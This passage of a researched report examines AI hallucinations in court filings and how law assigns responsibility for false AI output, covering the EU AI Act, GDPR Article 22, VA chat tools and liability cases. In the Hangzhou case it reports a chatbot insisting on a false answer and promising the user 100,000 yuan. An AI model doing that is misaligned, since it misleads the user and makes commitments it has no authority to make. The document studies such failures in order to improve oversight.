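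Judges make such errors too. Later in 2025 Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised two judges for publishing faulty rulings, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that the documented cases now include judges' own orders. The judge is the most clearly named decision-maker in a case, but a losing party can't seek $3,000 in costs from her as it could from an opposing lawyer. The usual remedy is an appeal, which takes time and money and depends on someone checking the citations. A person without a lawyer is the least likely to check them.

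Even a careful judge can accidentally spread a false case. Castel attached a copy of one invented opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, at first included the invented opinion's full text and added links to other fake cases. Within days, they replaced the text with an image. By June 2026, only one other court had cited the invented case, in a ruling about the dangers of hallucinations. The databases' quick correction seems to have contained the error.

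### New rules about checking

Several courts now ask the person who signs a filing to vouch explicitly for its citations. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed requiring signers to state that their citations, quotations and accounts of rulings are not fabricated. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt it. In June the Ninth Circuit took a narrower approach in *Lnu v. Blanche*. It fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required their firm to certify its filings for two years.

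Such promises add little to the duties lawyers already have. In 2025, a Texas judge told a lawyer, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney's AI Mistakes* (2025). The promises may help as reminders, particularly for people without lawyers. But the experiments on reminders described earlier were short, and Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risk and then file false citations anyway.

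Shay Elbaum has proposed requiring everyone to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). A lawyer who has to find a copy before filing would normally discover that an invented case does not exist. But the lawyers in *Mata* did submit copies, so the rule would need to specify that the copies come from a court or a recognised database.

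### Have penalties, rules or automatic checks worked?

Personal liability has not stopped false citations. Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. The numbers might have been higher without penalties, but there is little evidence of how many false citations liability has prevented.

People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers, because they don't face professional discipline. If the threat to lawyers' money and licences were a strong deterrent, lawyers' share of the cases should be shrinking. Their share was about 42% in Pfefferkorn's data from October 2025 and about 40% a year later. These figures don't suggest a strong deterrent, though AI use may have grown at different speeds in the two groups, which would skew the comparison.

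The penalties may be too small and too uncertain to deter false citations. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 record a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. If, for illustration, one false filing in ten were caught, and a lawyer who was caught had a 27% chance of paying $3,000, the expected payment would be about $80 per false filing, less than many lawyers charge for an hour of checking. Public embarrassment and the risk of suspension probably worry lawyers more than the payments.

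Judges also disagree about what deserves a penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Some payments have become much larger, reaching $110,204 in one Oregon case. But a large penalty can't deter a lawyer who doesn't realise he is taking a risk.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline in 2026. This is plausible, but the most detailed test gives mixed results. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT models by having them draft the same 92 legal documents. About 25% of the citations from early models were false. The share fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document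 and chose lesser-known ones, which take longer to check. The study ended before the models of 2026 appeared, so it doesn't rule out Charlotin's explanation.

The fall could also reflect a change in the kind of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, which observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. Confirming that a case exists won't expose these errors, so if they are replacing invented cases, courts may record fewer problems even though briefs are no more accurate.

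Automatic checks can help, but nobody has shown that they reduce false citations in real filings. The best checker that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested, an agent running on GPT-5, caught 84.4% of planted errors. Judging by its overall score, only about 41% of its warnings were correct. It reliably caught nonexistent cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references. It also found real errors in briefs that predate language models, so some mistakes that courts now blame on AI may be human errors.

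A court that began checking every filing for false citations would probably record more of them at first, even if lawyers had become more careful. To learn whether its rules and penalties work, the court would need to look up every citation in a random sample of filings each year and compare the results with those from courts that had not changed their rules.

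## What do laws and regulators require, and who is liable?

Lawyers answer personally for what they file, but few other people who act on a model's output have a duty like that. Most rules on AI bind organisations: the provider that makes a system or the deployer that uses it. Six rules that call for human judgement stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | Status |
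|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems | Applies from the same dates |
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Whoever decides, and sometimes whoever supplies a score | Make no significant decision solely by automated means, with exceptions | In force since 2018 |
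| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Test, monitor and oversee "high-impact" AI | In force since April 2025 |
| California's SB 1120 | Health insurers | Leave judgements of medical necessity to licensed clinicians | In force since January 2025 |
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 174 | Banks with their own credit-risk models | Validate the models and add human judgement | In force since 2014 |

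### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some have sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as deciding who gets a loan, a job or a public benefit. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts.

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help those people "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since training in AI did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial from flawed advice. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer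 acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it seems dangerous, report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a system listed in the annex helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so.

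These duties meet several of the conditions for real accountability described earlier, but not all. Article 26 doesn't mention time for review, unless "support" includes it. The logs will show what the system produced, but not necessarily whether the reviewer opened the source. Regulators will be able to fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act places no duty on the person who oversees the system.

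Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. Language models change often, so their exemption may not last long.

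One duty already applies, but the July regulation weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

It is also unclear how the Act will treat a general chatbot used for a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so a benefits office that used an ordinary chatbot to judge claims could become responsible for its design. But Article 6 exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment and don't materially influence the outcome, provided they don't profile people. An office might argue that its model only prepares files for an officer. That argument looks weak if the officer almost always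 follows the model, but someone would have to obtain figures on how often that happens to rebut it.

Organisations may also comply with Article 26 in their documents but not in practice. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. The Act would probably not help the care home's residents in any case, because its list of high-risk uses doesn't include summarising an inspection report or allocating rooms.

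### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, another law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

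Article 22 covers "solely" automated decisions. European regulators don't accept a clerk's token approval of every refusal as a way around it. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to evade the rules on automated decisions. In CJEU (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal how it had weighted the information behind it, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. A German court had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that, in those circumstances, calculating the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly"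 on it.

A narrower reading would have left the woman with nobody to ask for an explanation. As the German court pointed out, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring because it would not have been treated as making a decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't have the information. The ruling places the duty on the organisation that produced the score and can explain it. If a benefits office bought fraud scores from a supplier and its officers suspended nearly every claim with a high score, the supplier might be responsible for those suspensions too.

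Article 22 is harder to apply to summaries than to scores, because an officer may not know how much one sentence in a summary influenced her. The article also covers only the processing of personal data, so it would probably not cover a false sentence about fire doors, even if that sentence led a manager to move twelve people.

Adding a nominal reviewer may therefore take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR altogether, whereas under the AI Act it will look like compliance. To challenge either result, a claimant would need much the same records of how the reviewer worked.

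The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 from a right into a list of situations that permit automated decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that companies could then rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that the member states' draft of May 2026 restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the contract point into the law's explanatory notes. He is a critic of Europe's privacy regulators and regards this as a retreat. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. The existing article applies until the two sides settle on a text.

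### Chat tools in American veterans' hospitals

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. For federal agencies, the main rule is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under it, AI is "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as health and safety. Its examples include diagnosis and treatment. An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train users, provide human oversight and accountability, offer remedies or appeals, and consult users and the public.

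The phrase "principal basis" is vague enough that an agency can say a person's judgement is always the principal basis for its decisions and that the AI only helps. The memorandum also binds agencies but not their suppliers, and documents of this kind usually give citizens no right to sue.

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large health system for veterans, found that clinicians were using general-purpose chat tools without the safeguards for high-impact AI. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two tools that accept patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA could not measure how often clinicians used them, but staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal app. The inspectors classed 79 as clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summaries and six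 for other purposes. VA had not centrally selected or tested these prompts.

VA applied the safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, but not to the chat tools, even though most of the clinical prompts asked the chat tools to do similar work. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors called this analogy flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

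Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA had applied the high-impact label to 215 of its 367 uses of AI, but not to the chat tools. It seems to have classified those tools by their intended purpose rather than by how clinicians used them. A VA official told Nextgov earlier in the year that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care. That may be true, but a doctor who reads "no known allergies" in a record may still rely on it when prescribing.

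The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences were hallucinated, and 44% of those errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment. So about 0.66% of sentences contained a serious hallucination. If errors occur independently, a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. That is a serious omission rate of about 0.6%, close to the rate for hallucinations. VA's own tools may have higher or lower error rates.

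The review didn't report that a false AI output had harmed any patient, but VA had no good way to find out. Its system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and when the inspectors searched it for any mention of AI, they found none. This is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because a safety manager may record a wrong dose as a medication error without knowing that AI wrote the note behind it, and nothing in the patient's record identifies text from a chat tool.

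Responsibility had passed to individual clinicians. One of VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Under M-25-21, agencies are to remove bureaucratic obstacles to innovation and also manage risks in proportion. VA followed the first instruction more closely than the second. Its National Center for Patient Safety had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the reporting system's list of causes but had not received a decision. The center had held only one meeting about AI with the health system's digital office.

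The inspectors made three recommendations:

1. Define which clinical uses of general chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Consider whether the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should also cover chat tools.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to report problems.

VA agreed with the second and third, agreed "in principle" with the first, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. It had already given its patient safety centre a place on the committee that assesses AI, and it plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. The new guidance will cover testing, monitoring, training and penalties for inappropriate use. Penalties could backfire by leading clinicians to hide their use of AI, which is easy while their notes aren't labelled.

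The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They said this was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions. VA could say the same about its clinicians. But the inspectors said they had checked the output against the source material and took full responsibility for the report, whereas VA had no system for confirming that its clinicians did so.

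### Rules for insurers and banks

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is more specific about who decides. Health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary. The law lets them use AI when reviewing treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

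Requiring a licensed reviewer doesn't guarantee that the reviewer reads the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so similar reviews of medical necessity would break the California law. But the law sets no minimum time, and a regulator would need records of how long each review took to prove a breach.

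Banking rules address how a person's judgement and a model's output should be combined, which the other rules mostly leave open. Some EU banks have their regulator's approval to use their own statistical models to rate loans and calculate how much capital they need in case borrowers default. Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to compare the models' outputs with actual outcomes. People must review the ratings and take account of relevant information that the models ignore. The banks must also document how they combine human judgement with the models' results.

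The rule aims to keep banks solvent and does little for a borrower with an unfair rating. It also covers only the models that produce the ratings. A false sentence in a chatbot's summary of a company's accounts could affect a loan officer's judgement without the chatbot counting as one of those models. Summaries are also harder to validate. A bank learns how good its ratings were when borrowers repay or default, but a false summary may never be discovered unless somebody checks the accounts.

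Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a financial institution will be able to meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with financial law on internal governance. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it helps customers only if the institution's internal controls check for harm to customers as well as its own losses.

### Who has paid for false output?

The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the correct rule, which didn't allow claims after travel. The airline refused to pay. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

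Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal said this treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Courts have since been unreceptive to such arguments. In the humanities grants case, for example, the judge refused to let the government blame ChatGPT.

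The Air Canada ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably not a language model, since the conversation predated ChatGPT. But the reasoning should also apply to generative AI, because it depends on the company's duty of care rather than on the kind of software. Air Canada was the deployer, so the case did not settle when providers are liable.

A Chinese court considered a provider's liability in a judgment that became public in January 2026. An AI chatbot had given a user false information about a university's campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the chatbot could not make promises on the company's behalf, because it was not a legal person and the company had not authorised it to. The court treated the chatbot as a service, not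 a product, so the user had to prove the provider was at fault. It found that the provider had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps to reduce them, and that the user had not shown any real loss.

OpenAI won an American case for similar reasons. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found this was untrue and published nothing. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim. The judge held that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had also failed to prove that OpenAI was negligent, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

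A German court gave less protection to a provider whose chatbot posts in public. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, but Campact relies on donations. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from spreading the claim, and treated Grok's posts as the company's own statements. Because an injunction awards no compensation, the court did not have to decide whether xAI had been careless or how much the claim had harmed Campact.

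These cases come from different legal systems and none is from a country's highest court, but the differences between them make some sense. The Chinese and American claimants lost partly because a single user had seen the false statement and it had done little damage. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, claims much heavier losses. It sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers cancelled contracts after an AI summary in Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Those customers were using a search engine, not testing a chatbot, and some had no reason to doubt what they read.

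### Can providers pass the risk to users?

Providers use their contracts to make users responsible for checking output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users required them to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The terms also barred them from using output about a person for important decisions on matters such as credit, housing or medical care. OpenAI limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the user's fees for the past year.

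Critics of this arrangement argue that it makes people who can't fix the model bear the losses from its errors. Suppose a provider could remove a common kind of error for £1 million, and the error costs 10,000 deployers £500 each. The repair would prevent £5 million in losses, but if the deployers bear all of those losses, the provider gains only if they would otherwise leave or would pay more for the better model. The deployers can only check the model's output, each paying separately to catch the same error. Penalties for users who fail to check haven't stopped the errors either, as the lawyers' cases show.

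Another weakness of warnings is that they reach only the person using the model. The journalist in the *Walters* case had seen OpenAI's warnings. In the care home, the assistant saw one, the manager saw only a briefing note, and the residents saw nothing. A warning may be a fair answer to a complaint from a user who ignored it, but the people with the most to lose never had the chance to read it.

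The argument for holding deployers liable is that they control how the model is used. The care company knows what a summary is for, while the provider of a general model doesn't. The company also decides how much time the manager has to check the summary and whether she can see the original report. If providers had to pay for every harmful error, they would probably raise prices for all customers to cover the most dangerous uses, or refuse to answer medical and legal questions. Deployers would also have less reason to check summaries against the original reports.

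Both arguments are strong, and they support dividing liability according to what each party could have prevented. A provider can fix known faults, measure and publish error rates, announce updates and avoid advertising a model for work it fails at. A deployer can choose suitable uses, limit an agent's access and give reviewers time. The individual reviewer can check the source, if the deployer has made that possible. The AI Act follows roughly this division, but its main duties on high-risk systems don't yet apply, and it doesn't itself provide compensation.

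The EU's Product Liability Directive could give injured people a stronger claim against the makers of AI systems. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so someone injured by a defective system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract, and another party's mistake doesn't reduce what they owe the victim. If a resident died in a fire after a defective AI system had misreported the doors, the family could claim in full from the system's maker, even if the manager had failed to check them. The maker might then try to recover part of the payment from the care company.

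The family would still have to show that the summary made the system defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A provider would answer that everyone knows language models make mistakes. It could also point to the directive's explanatory notes, which exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. No court has decided whether a false sentence from a model is a fault in the software or merely incorrect information. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a claimant who lost her benefits because of a false summary could not use it.
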